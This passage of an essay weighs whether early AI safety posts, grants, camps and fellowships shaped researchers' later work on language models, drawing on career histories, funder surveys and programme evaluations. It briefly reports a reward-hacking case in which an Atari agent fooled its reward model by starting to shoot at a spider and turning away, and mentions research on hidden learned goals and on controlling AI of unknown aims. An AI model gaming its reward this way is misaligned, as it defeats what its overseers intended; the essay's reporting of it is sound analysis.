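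He used very little of the thesis's mathematics in his later work. He kept reinforcement learning as a framework, and he had already praised Atari games in the thesis as a test for learning agents. He also thanked Tom Everitt and Laurent Orseau there, who later worked with him on the safety gridworlds, and named interruptibility among the safety problems that the theory could help with. None of these connections extends to InstructGPT.

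The thesis isn't really a product of the early groups either. The university paid Leike's scholarship, while MIRI supported some workshops and was one of several organisations that covered his travel. If anything, the thesis is evidence of selection, because it shows he took the risks of advanced AI seriously before he had spent much time at FHI or DeepMind.

### Shlegeris, and those who never moved

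In his acknowledgements, Leike lists Buck Shlegeris among his fellow students and thanks him for the encouragement to read LessWrong, a website where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Shlegeris was therefore already recommending this material to other people by late 2016. His interest can hardly have come from MIRI, though MIRI may have turned it into a job.

It is harder to say how MIRI affected the direction of his research. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, so there is no early paper by Shlegeris to compare with his later work. Redwood studies how developers could use powerful AI systems safely without being sure what goals those systems have. That question partly overlaps with the 2019 paper on learned goals, in which Hubinger and colleagues thanked Shlegeris for his comments on a draft. He may well have picked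 up the problem at MIRI, but he might also have picked it up from the finished paper.

Garrabrant, who also co-wrote that paper, never left agent foundations, and some of CHAI's alumni went into robotics. Their early projects may have influenced them more than Hubinger's influenced him. Someone who spends years on a mathematical theory and then continues for another ten has been strongly influenced by that early work.

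Most early subjects did not lead towards language models, so the more firmly a project shaped its researchers, the more likely they were to stay on subjects other than language models. This is awkward for the human-capital defence. Leike and Evans support that defence largely because their early projects had so little influence on what they studied later.

### What agent foundations left behind

Hubinger's case is the best place to look for evidence that agent foundations taught people something they later used on language models. The 2019 paper was about machine learning, so it was not agent foundations in the strict sense, but it borrowed from the subject. It was concerned with what a system is aiming for internally, rather than only how it behaves. It also related one of its main ideas to earlier work by Garrabrant and David Manheim on how a measure stops being reliable when an agent with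 other goals can influence it. That way of framing the problem reached Anthropic's experiments through the 2019 paper.

This was a habit of thought rather than a technique, since none of the experiments relies on a theorem about ideal agents. Leike's thesis, by contrast, used one of MIRI's technical tools, the reflective oracle. This imaginary device can answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. It lets ideal agents reason about one another without an endless regress of "she thinks that I think". Leike used it to show that certain agents, each learning about the others, will eventually settle into strategies that none of them can improve much by changing alone.

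Paul Christiano helped develop reflective oracles with two MIRI researchers in 2015. Two years later, he and Leike were both working on human feedback, and that work did not use the oracles. The mathematics may have sharpened their thinking, but the papers offer no way to distinguish that from the simpler explanation that they were already sharp thinkers.

### Why famous cases look continuous

Biographies tend to exaggerate how much of an early project carries over into later work, because the biographer knows how the career turned out and can choose which early paper to mention. If a researcher wrote ten early papers, and each had an independent 20% chance of resembling their later work by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

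Fame adds to the problem because a researcher who stays with one question becomes known for it, and their later papers make the early one better known. If Hubinger had gone back to software in 2020, "Risks from Learned Optimization" might now be obscure.

As with the career counts, it would be fairer to follow everyone on the early papers. The 2019 papers by Hubinger, Gleave and Shah had sixteen authors between them. Four (those three and Garrabrant) have appeared as cases in this section, and another four (Russell, Levine, Abbeel and Dragan) were already established professors. The careers of the remaining eight would better show what such a project usually does for a junior researcher.

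The table compares each person's early project with their later work on language models. "Broadly" means that much of the field works on the shared problem. A "no" in the last column means only that the early publications discussed here contain no such plan.

| Researcher | Same problem | Same method | Same collaborators | Plan on record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Yes, and the later agenda cites the early paper | No | No | Partly: the early paper named the gap in knowledge |
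| Krakovna | Broadly | Partly: collecting examples | Some, at DeepMind | No |
| Gleave | Yes, but many outsiders shared it | Partly: searching for inputs that cause failure | Mostly new | Partly: attacks as a way to improve robustness |
| Shah | Broadly | No | Dragan, at the same company | Only for the robot work |
| Evans | Broadly | Slightly: comparing programs with people | No | No |
| Leike | Broadly | No | No | No: the thesis argued for theory |
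| Shlegeris | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

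## What researchers say influenced them

Papers may never cite a colleague's advice or a lesson from a failed idea, so it is worth asking researchers what influenced them. Open Philanthropy surveyed a few hundred people about their influences in 2020 and again in 2023, though only some of them did alignment research. They gave a lot of the credit to careers advice, student groups, books and conversations. FHI was among the strongest influences in 2020, but in 2023 only 3% of respondents put it in their top four.

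Nobody asked the respondents how an early project affected their later choice of research problems, so the surveys can't test for a direction effect. Jan Leike discussed this in two interviews. He said that his doctoral work on ideal agents gave him a useful general picture of advanced AI, but that much of the technical detail did not carry over.

### Who answered the 2020 survey

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that he and Claire Zabel ran for Open Philanthropy from September to November 2020. It covered people who did or were interested in longtermist work, which gives great weight to how the distant future turns out. Many respondents worked on AI or on preventing pandemics. Others were building up effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

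Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered. They got $200 each for what was probably about three hours' work. Advisers in the various fields had suggested most of the names. Open Philanthropy asked them to suggest only people they valued so highly that they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person magically barred from the field.

Open Philanthropy also wanted people whose careers looked much more valuable than they had in mid-2017. This would have excluded someone like Paul Christiano, who already had a strong reputation by then, and most people who had been around early but had done nothing very impressive since. For example, a researcher who spent 2014 at MIRI and then drifted away probably never got an invitation.

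Most of the influences respondents reported seem to date from 2015 to 2018, which is at least the right period for judging the early groups. But the respondents were fairly young, and many had not settled on a field. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 39% of them had a doctorate or were working towards one.

### How Rose and Zabel measured influence

Respondents first thought back to their teenage years and listed anything that had increased their expected positive impact on the world. They were supposed to leave out advantages they shared with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. They then chose the four most important. Later they rated how much each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them.

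Open Philanthropy calculated four measures from the answers:

| Measure | What it counts | Did respondents see a list first? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | The four items each person chose from their own brainstorm | No |
| Free-text mentions | People who mentioned the item anywhere in the brainstorm | No |
| Impact points | Ratings of the 34 listed influences | Yes |
| Top influences | The three listed influences that each person thought had helped most | Yes |

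In impact points, "slightly helped" was worth 1, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the equivalent answers for hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. When a respondent ticked more than one box, Rose took the average. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

Each respondent also had a weight, which was Open Philanthropy's best guess at how much good that person's career would do. One person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two people with weights of 100. The weighted score of an influence *j* was its share of all the points:

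**Share of *j* = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢₖ**

Here wᵢ is the weight of respondent *i*, rᵢⱼ is that person's rating of *j*, and the denominator is the sum of the weighted ratings of every influence *k*. In an invented example, one respondent with a weight of 300 who ticked "helped a lot" would add 3,000 points. Twenty respondents with weights of 50 who ticked "helped" would add the same total.

Weighting makes sense for a funder that cares most about future leaders, but it builds the funder's opinions into the results. One adviser first guessed a weight for each of the 217 people, many of whom they didn't know, and others changed the figures they disagreed with. People who had worked in the field for longer tended to get higher weights. Advisers may also have given someone a higher weight because a well-known organisation had hired them, which would make that organisation look more influential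 than it was. Leaving out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of the sample, made little difference to the main results.

### What scored highest

Seven influences did well on several measures: the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. OpenAI, LessWrong, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, did as well on some measures but much worse on others.

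No influence got more than 10% of the impact points, and the highest-scoring one got about forty times as many as the lowest. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. A high rank could also depend on few respondents. FHI came fifth on the unweighted count, though fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it among their top factors.

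FHI's place near the top reflects well on its funders, but it doesn't show that the institute's technical safety posts were responsible. Rose had a category for broad, strategic research outside the usual academic subjects, and most people in it were associated with FHI or Open Philanthropy. So at least some of FHI's people in the sample were not doing technical alignment. FHI's score also excludes Bostrom's writing, which had a separate entry.

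MIRI was on the list of 34 but reached neither tier. The writing of its co-founder, Yudkowsky, scored higher than everything else the institute did. Some of the Center for Applied Rationality's score came from AI risk programmes it ran with MIRI, and Rose generally split the credit for those equally between the two. Even so, this is a weak result for an institute whose supporters hoped it would get more people thinking about AI risk.

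OpenAI's high scores came largely from its own employees, who tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their expected impact. But a job at a leading AI company increases a safety researcher's expected impact even if she learns nothing there, because she is close to the systems that matter. An employee who ticked "helped a lot" might have meant that OpenAI had trained her, as the human-capital defence requires, or only that it was a good place to have an impact.

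### Contact with people

Only the brainstorm allowed a fair comparison between organisations and individuals, because the list of 34 included people only as authors. Among the top factors that Rose could sort, organisations got about 40% of the credit, and direct contact with specific people, such as advice or a friendship, got about 30%. Books, blogs and other writings got 15%, and groups and discussion sites got 10%.

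However, Rose could sort only 38% of the 867 items that respondents listed. The others included a supportive family and an altruistic nature. Organisations made up about 15% of all the items, and specific people about 12%.

On this measure, respondents gave about twice as much credit to other people as to writings. Some individuals had as much influence as whole organisations just by giving advice and making introductions. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents and did not require an invitation, also found personal contact among the most common answers.

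The survey didn't measure whether colleagues matter more than projects. The 15% is for things people read, and no category covers the content of a respondent's own research. A respondent who wrote "FHI" could have meant a project, a seminar, two years' salary or a colleague. Open Philanthropy suspected that some of the credit given to OpenAI belonged to individuals or small teams there.

The survey suggests that a funder should care about whom a new researcher will meet, and a research post is one way to arrange those meetings. Open Philanthropy found that 36% of respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas with some help from a friend, partner or other personal contact. No one person had introduced more than two of them. A few senior alignment researchers therefore can't have introduced most of these people to the ideas, though they may have given important advice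 later.

### The 2023 survey

The second survey covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations. They also listed their top four influences without seeing any suggestions, this time on the course of their careers. Asya reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team at the funder was supporting. These are some of the individual answers:

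| Influence | Respondents who put it in their top four | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The 60% figure is impressive evidence for the multiplier argument, which is how Asya uses it, but it has little to do with early research posts. A funder that supports student groups, careers advice and conferences has many chances to appear in a respondent's top four. The funder also chose whom to survey, and it is more likely to know people who went through its own programmes. Of the five early groups, only FHI appears in Asya's table of common answers.

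FHI's 3% is limited evidence of how much it influenced the people who worked there, because a student group or a website can reach far more people than an institute with room for a few dozen. If, hypothetically, only twelve of the 329 respondents had ever worked at FHI, and all nine people who named it were among them, then three-quarters of the former staff surveyed would have put it in their top four. Calculating the true rate would require knowing how many respondents had worked there.

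The comparison with Redwood is more encouraging for the early groups, because Buck Shlegeris helped to build Redwood after leaving MIRI. As many people named Redwood as named FHI. In one of Asya's career stories, a Harvard student called Adam met Shlegeris at a retreat, applied to MATS, spent the programme at Redwood and then took time off from his degree to keep working there. Adam had already joined a student reading group on AI safety, where he made most of his close friends, so he might have found a similar job without Shlegeris. If not, MIRI deserves a little of the credit for Adam's career, through whatever it did for Shlegeris.

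Another person Asya quotes, who received a career grant from the funder and a fellowship at GovAI, is unusually careful about what would have happened otherwise. This person would probably have found a way into AI governance "regardless", but the programmes made them useful much faster. That is still an entry effect, but it added perhaps a year or two of work rather than a whole career. A survey response listing the fellowship among four top influences would look the same in either case.

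### How far to trust the answers

Open Philanthropy ran both surveys and funded many of the things respondents could praise. In 2020 it knew who had given each answer, though it offered an anonymous form for anything people preferred to say privately. Its own scores suggest that this, or at least the wording of the questions, affected the answers. It came first or second on the measures that used its list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of names themselves. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, partly because people may have been thanking it for its grants to other organisations on the list.

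The list also changed what people said about other influences. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves. They named an organisation, a piece of writing or a meeting place as a top factor, then later chose something over it that they had not named as a top factor. He suspected that people who see a name sometimes judge whether they like it instead of whether it helped them. But a list can also remind people of something they had forgotten. He recommended giving the four measures roughly equal weight.

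Rose describes the 2020 data as primarily about success stories, with very little on people who started towards this kind of work and turned away. Respondents were more likely to report bad experiences with organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. Anyone driven away completely by those experiences would not have been among the respondents. A survey of AI Safety Camp participants can at least start with everyone who attended.

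Open Philanthropy may have some better evidence. In its 2020 questionnaire, it told respondents that it would ask in a later section whether some other event could have had a similar effect on them. Those answers would be guesses, but they would at least be about the counterfactual, and none of the four measures uses them.

A survey would need different questions to measure the direction effect. It could ask people which problem they worked on in their first post, which one they work on now, and when they first considered switching. Respondents in 2020 instead rated influences on their "positive impact", so a scientist who learned at FHI that she hated theory could give the same answer as one who built her career on the theory she learned there.

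### Continuity in hindsight

Open Philanthropy also cautioned that some of the 2020 respondents, when asked at what age they would ideally have encountered the ideas of effective altruism, may have remembered their teenage selves as more sympathetic to those ideas than they had been. Christiano's later recollection that he expected human feedback to work on language models by 2017 could be distorted in the same way, though there is no evidence that it is.

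Other people's summaries can make a career look tidier too. Filan (2021) introduced Evan Hubinger on his podcast as a MIRI researcher who had interned at OpenAI, where he did theoretical safety research with Christiano. Hubinger had also worked as a software engineer at three companies and designed a programming language. The introduction in Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, went straight from theory at MIRI to stress-testing at Anthropic. A listener who heard only the second introduction might give MIRI all the credit for training Hubinger, when some of it may belong to Christiano and OpenAI, or to ordinary software jobs.

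Leike's interviews are more useful because he gave them in 2018 and 2019, before his work on InstructGPT, so that work couldn't have shaped his account of what influenced him.

### What Leike said about his training

In the December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said he became interested in the safety of human-level AI in about 2012, from reading online during his master's degree. At the time he was working on software verification, which means proving that programs do what they should. He chose theory for his doctorate partly because he wanted results that would last.

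In 2019 he still thought that AIXI, the ideal agent he had studied, was a helpful model of what an advanced system might do. He called it a "mistake" to have got lost in technical details that help a researcher publish but don't transfer to real systems. He also found that the mathematics of reinforcement learning could not explain why it worked with neural networks. Examples with only two states could break even a much simpler method of approximation. He chose to learn to run experiments rather than build a new theory.

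Here he says fairly clearly that an early project taught him a way of thinking and little else that he could use directly. His comments on skills are less favorable to the early groups. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), he called his doctorate a very good decision and said that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had taught him a lot. But he recommended a doctorate because it teaches research skills, and he said that anyone who could already do machine learning research had what they needed for safety. He thought newcomers often rushed into safety and should build their skills first. On that view, a good university department could teach most of the skills they need.

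He gave FHI no comparable credit in the 2018 interview. He had gone there for about six months to do theory, then decided that it was easier to make progress with experiments and that too few people were trying them. DeepMind suited him better because he could question leading experts in many subjects, including two famous professors who sat across from his desk.

The two interviews differ slightly about when Leike changed his mind. In 2019 he said that DeepMind's success with Atari games and with AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, had convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. When the interviewer suggested that he had moved from his doctorate to DeepMind and experiments, he said that was basically right, leaving out his months at FHI. But AlphaGo won its famous match in March 2016, and he seems to have gone to FHI after that, still intending to do theory. The change was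 probably slower than it sounds in the later interview.

Leike's early work on human feedback taught him a more practical lesson. By 2019 his team had repeatedly seen agents find loopholes when people stopped giving feedback during training. In the Atari game Hero, an agent stood close to a spider, started to shoot and then turned away. The reward model gave it points as if it had hit the spider, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely without harming the spider. Leike said the solution was to keep a person watching and correcting the agent as it learned. He had seen the same kind of failure in the 2017 experiments, so he was describing, at the time, a lesson from one project that he was using in the next.

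*Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) accurately introduces Leike's years at DeepMind as work on human feedback and recursive reward modelling. Language models made his method famous, but in interviews from those years he was preparing for a different kind of machine. In 2018 his example of where human feedback might lead was a household robot. In 2019 he wanted agents that could do most of what a person does with a mouse and keyboard, and he warned against limiting the field to systems that answer questions.

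## Evaluations of early grants and training programmes

Open Philanthropy's career surveys mostly reached people who had done well. Lists of grants and camp participants also include people who had not, so they allow a fairer test of the human-capital defence. Two evaluations start from such lists and include years before 2020. One covers the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects intended to protect the distant future. The other covers AI Safety Camp, a short programme for newcomers.

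Between 5% and 10% of the camp's participants seem to have become safety researchers because of it, at a cost of perhaps $38,000 per researcher. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for research posts at the early groups.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviewed the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and deliberately kept the searches brief. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest.

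| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first sight, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

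The six grants with little information are a serious gap. They averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, and excluding them raises the success rate to 65%. Finding no output in a search is also poor evidence that a grant failed. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Even a complete set of ratings would provide little evidence about careers, because Sempere was judging projects. He published only two of his individual assessments, one of a community centre in Moscow and the other of Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the project more successful than expected, but noted that he couldn't measure what mattered most, whether the videos produced researchers or donors.

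Most of the money went to things other than alignment research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) and *April 2019* (2019) list 26 grants worth $970,650 across the two rounds. Sempere's count of 28 probably includes two recommendations that private donors ended up funding. The fund's grants included support for a biosecurity summit and a forecasting website. MIRI received $90,000 over the two rounds. Only five grants, worth $130,000 altogether, paid individuals to do technical alignment research or prepare for it.

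#### The five technical grantees

Alex Turner, who received $30,000, is the easiest of the five to trace. In 2019 he was a doctoral student looking for a way to limit an AI system's side effects. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought this work "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems. He recommended the grant anyway because he admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics and sought criticism early, and because researchers he trusted liked the work. Turner later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

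The grant to Turner clearly backed a person rather than a project, and it seems to have succeeded. But it didn't bring him into safety work, because he was already in the field. He had designed his method the summer before and had been an intern at CHAI, and he wanted the money so that he could spend less time teaching. The grant gave him some months of research, which may have been valuable.

Three others, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, got $30,000 each to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended them, wrote that he learned a lot whenever he talked to them. He had also co-founded a company with Srinivasan. Kunapuli and Srinivasan had left companies and chosen AI safety before they got the money, so if the grants affected their entry into the field, they probably changed only its timing. The fifth, Orpheus Lummis, got $10,000 to study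 machine learning before a doctorate. Neither the fund's lists nor Sempere's public review gives a later job for any of these four, so only one of the five has a traceable career in the field.

Johannes Heidecke, later OpenAI's head of safety systems, has had the most striking career of anyone on the April 2019 list. The fund gave him $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, not to do research. Running a short course prepares someone differently than a research post does, and it costs much less to fund.

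Sempere's review did not cover the next round. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes a grant to Sören Mindermann for a doctorate on AI strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists him at the Mila institute in Montreal and as scientific adviser to the report's chair during the planning stage. He too had a record in the field, including work with Stuart Armstrong on inferring preferences.

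Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work to what they proposed seemed to do significantly better. People may first show unpaid that they can do the work and get funding later. Choosing grantees this way is sensible, but it makes it harder to separate the effect of a grant from the effect of selection.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018. Participants join a small team with a mentor, spend a few weeks on a research project, and write up what they find. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp.

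The camp's organisers commissioned the study from Arb Research for $10,000. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp, and Leech appears in the results as a typical example of the researchers it produced. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. These ties don't mean that the numbers are wrong, and the study includes the least flattering estimate alongside the others.

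Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from camps 4 to 6, all of which ran online. Twenty-one had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Excluding those who had already done research in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whom the camp plausibly turned towards safety, including Fabien Roger, who went to Redwood.

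This filter could be wrong in either direction. It would miss an experienced machine learning researcher who moved into safety only because of the camp, and it could credit the camp for a student with no research experience who was already heading into safety research. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing after it might have done so anyway.

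They also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies. Four people (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. But people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton estimates the rate at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

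#### The cost of an additional researcher

The calculation is simple:

**Cost per additional researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants per year × share who changed course)**

The organisers proposed a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants. Their headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the smaller budget with the lower rate and the larger budget with the higher one. The table shows the other combinations as well:

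| Share who changed course | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $188,000 |

Eight people out of 101 is also a small number. Even if Holton and Yagudin judged all eight correctly, the true rate could easily be between 4% and 15%, which at the larger budget means a cost of $20,000 to $75,000.

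The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly spent about $53,000 a year on each person it paid to retrain for safety work. The camp, with a budget of $300,000, costs less than that per additional researcher if it turns at least 5.7% of its participants into researchers. I think it probably does, but 5.7% is close to the bottom of Holton's range, so the comparison isn't settled. At 1.6%, the camp would cost more than three times as much per additional researcher as the fund spent per person.

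The results may not apply to the earliest camps. Jan Kulveit, who had organised a summer school on AI safety with one of the fund's grants, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as a group. Leech recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants because nearly all of them were serious, so self-selection is a bigger concern there.

### Bringing people in sooner

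Holton and Yagudin used a simple model of how much a research field produces:

**Output of the field = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation**

Allocation means how well researchers are matched to projects. The first term corresponds to the entry effect, productivity to the skill effect, and allocation most closely to the direction effect. They left out effort, productivity and allocation because all three are hard to measure and, they reasoned, a camp lasting a few weeks probably can't change them for long. This is reasonable for a short camp, but judging a five-year research post the same way would leave out most of the argument for it.

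Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that even the entry effect was defined too narrowly. He sees much of his programme's value in helping people who might have entered the field anyway become competent researchers much sooner. Counting only the people who entered because of a programme leaves out this benefit. The Long-Term Future Fund made a grant for a similar purpose in August 2019, when it gave Joar Skalse $10,000 to learn machine learning so that he could do productive safety research earlier than he otherwise would.

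BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* separates the two kinds of gain. It followed 342 people who had taken BlueDot's introductory course. Eighteen were working roughly full-time on AI safety when they started, and 123 were later on. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would be doing something else without the course. The course therefore drew at most 6% of the class into the field, which is within Holton's range for the camp. A report that gave only the increase of 105 would have overstated the number of people the course drew in about fivefold.

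Credit becomes still harder to assign when people attend several programmes. One former camp participant described leaving his job, spending four months on his camp project while taking an introductory course, going through MATS, and then living on a research grant. Every organisation on that path could truthfully count him as an alumnus who now does alignment research, so adding up their totals could count him four or five times.

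The value of a convert also depends on timing. Holton first estimated that the camp might yield 333 years of research per million dollars, assuming each new researcher worked for ten years. After Joel Becker, another commenter, objected that a standard model in the field discounts future research by 20% a year, Holton cut the figure to about 75 years. He added that this would fall by half if people took three years to get started.

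### Early internships and fellowships

There is little outcome data on the early groups' own short programmes, but what exists for CHAI is useful. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) names nine interns from the first two years. It was published in January 2019, early enough that the interns' later careers can be counted fairly. Two of the nine, Beth Barnes and Alex Turner, went on to prominent safety careers. That is a good result for a semester-long programme, though CHAI may not have named every intern, and Barnes and Turner probably cared about AI risk before they arrived.

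Matthew Rahtz, another of the nine, said he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". His remark is consistent with the beginning of a direction effect, and he made it at the time rather than years later. CHAI did not record what he had changed his mind about or whether he acted on it.

MIRI's summer fellowship is mentioned mainly in the records of people who funded its graduates. Habryka reported in November 2019 that the Long-Term Future Fund had given $30,000 each to John Wentworth and Daniel Demski, who had both attended. Wentworth had proposed ideas there that excited MIRI's researchers. Demski's main project, a paper on the foundations of decision theory, grew out of discussions at the 2018 fellowship. Both men were going on to study agent foundations or something close to it, so the fellowship appears to have influenced what they worked on, though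 it didn't lead them toward language models. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's surveys gave some credit to workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, but the surveys can't show what happened to everyone who attended.

FHI's Research Scholars Programme gave people time to explore a range of subjects. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* covers the first ten to finish, eight of whom agreed to make their plans public. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the 2019 paper on learned goals, joined FHI's AI safety team. Ondrej Bajgar had a doctoral place at Oxford to study autonomous machines. The other six went into biosecurity, economics, AI ethics, security research, forecasting, and running the programme itself. If only van Merwijk counts as a technical safety researcher, the share is one in eight, and he clearly knew of the field already.

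In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, rosehadshar (2020) reports the scholars' own opinions. She managed the programme and was recruiting for its next intake. About 11 of the 19 scholars contributed, and she warned that they probably weren't representative.

#### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

The most expensive of these programmes paid for doctorates. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* announced about $1,245,000 over five years for seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists $2,325,000 for another eight, chosen from more than 175 applicants. The average across both classes is about $238,000 per student.

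Open Philanthropy's fellowship was the only programme here designed partly to influence what its participants researched. The fellows were already committed to machine learning, and Open Philanthropy gave them a broad mandate to think about which research would be most valuable as AI advanced. It also planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

It would be hard to learn much about the fellowship's influence from the careers of Open Philanthropy's fellows, because they were so accomplished when they applied. Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI program to beat leading professionals at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison was a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Comparing the subjects the fellows chose with those chosen by the strongest of the 340 or so unsuccessful applicants might show the fellowship's influence. Open Philanthropy's announcements contain the fellows' biographies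 at the time of the award and no later follow-up.

### What MATS alumni do

MATS is a good recent comparison, since it began in the winter of 2021–22 and its alumni entered a field that soon came to focus mainly on language models. It pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for a couple of months. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were working on alignment, the share of all alumni would be 36%.

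Even 36% is higher than the 30% of early researchers in the forward count who now lead or contribute to language-model safety work. The comparison favours MATS, because its alumni had applied to do this kind of work and had finished only a year or two earlier, and some will leave the field in time. But these figures offer little evidence that several years in an early post kept people in safety work more reliably than a few months at MATS.

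Unusually, MATS also asked alumni about skills. Nearly half said that the programme had improved their research or technical skills in ways that helped them pass job interviews, and 8% said it had made their publications much better. As for whether they would have published at all, 78% said that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. However, "possibly" can include a wide range of likelihoods, and 30% were keen enough to say they would have attended without a stipend.

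A later survey reached 123 alumni in 2025. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 chose better research or technical skill, the most common answer. Thirty chose a stronger résumé, 24 chose professional connections and 21 chose a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that contacts and credentials mattered more than skill, which is true only if the answers about résumés, connections and references are added together. It also cautioned that successful and engaged alumni were most likely to reply, and treated the results as an upper bound.

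Other short programmes report similar retention. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimates that 80% of the alumni of several fellowships now work in AI safety. The estimate was quick and relied on AI tools and subjective judgements about who counted.

### Whether a short programme could have done the same

If bringing people into the field was the only return on early funding, short programmes look like much better value. Open Philanthropy's 2018 and 2019 fellowships cost $476,000 per additional researcher if half of the fifteen fellows would otherwise have stayed out of safety research. That share is invented, and probably generous. The resulting cost is over twelve times the camp's $38,000, and two and a half times the most pessimistic estimate for the camp.

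The gap is smaller than it looks, because the fellowship paid for up to five years of training and research, while the camp leaves most of that for others to fund. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting an independent safety researcher costs $80,000 a year. Two years of that support would bring the full cost of each researcher gained through the camp to about $198,000. If a university or company pays instead, the camp still looks cheap to its original funder, who gets the later work at no extra cost.

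A stronger reply is that short programmes use up something that money can't quickly buy. Kidd argues that the tightest limit on producing safety researchers is the supply of people who can train them. CHAI's interns each had one of its doctoral students as a mentor, so there could have been no internship in 2017 without longer posts for the students. The same goes for MATS, where 72% of alumni in the 2024 survey called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant one. (Even more of them, 82%, said this of the other participants, who needed no early funding.)

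This justifies some long-term posts, but perhaps not many. Because a mentor can take on new people every year, a funder in 2016 might have done well to support a few researchers on condition that they taught. The mentors' research topics also matter little for this purpose, provided that they learned to do research well.

The rest of the case for long posts depends on whether they made people better researchers or led them to better problems. The evaluations can't settle this because they mostly count people who entered the field. Only MATS asked its alumni much about skill, and none of the evaluations measured whether an early project changed what someone chose to study later. A funder who relied on them would tend to prefer short programmes even if long posts did more good, because a new entrant who publishes one paper and a researcher who starts a new area of study each count as one person.

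On the evidence available, I would have moved some of the money spent on early research posts into camps and internships, but only as fast as good mentors could be found. The supply of mentors is still a limit. In the summer of 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places, and it needed around 100 mentors to fill those places.

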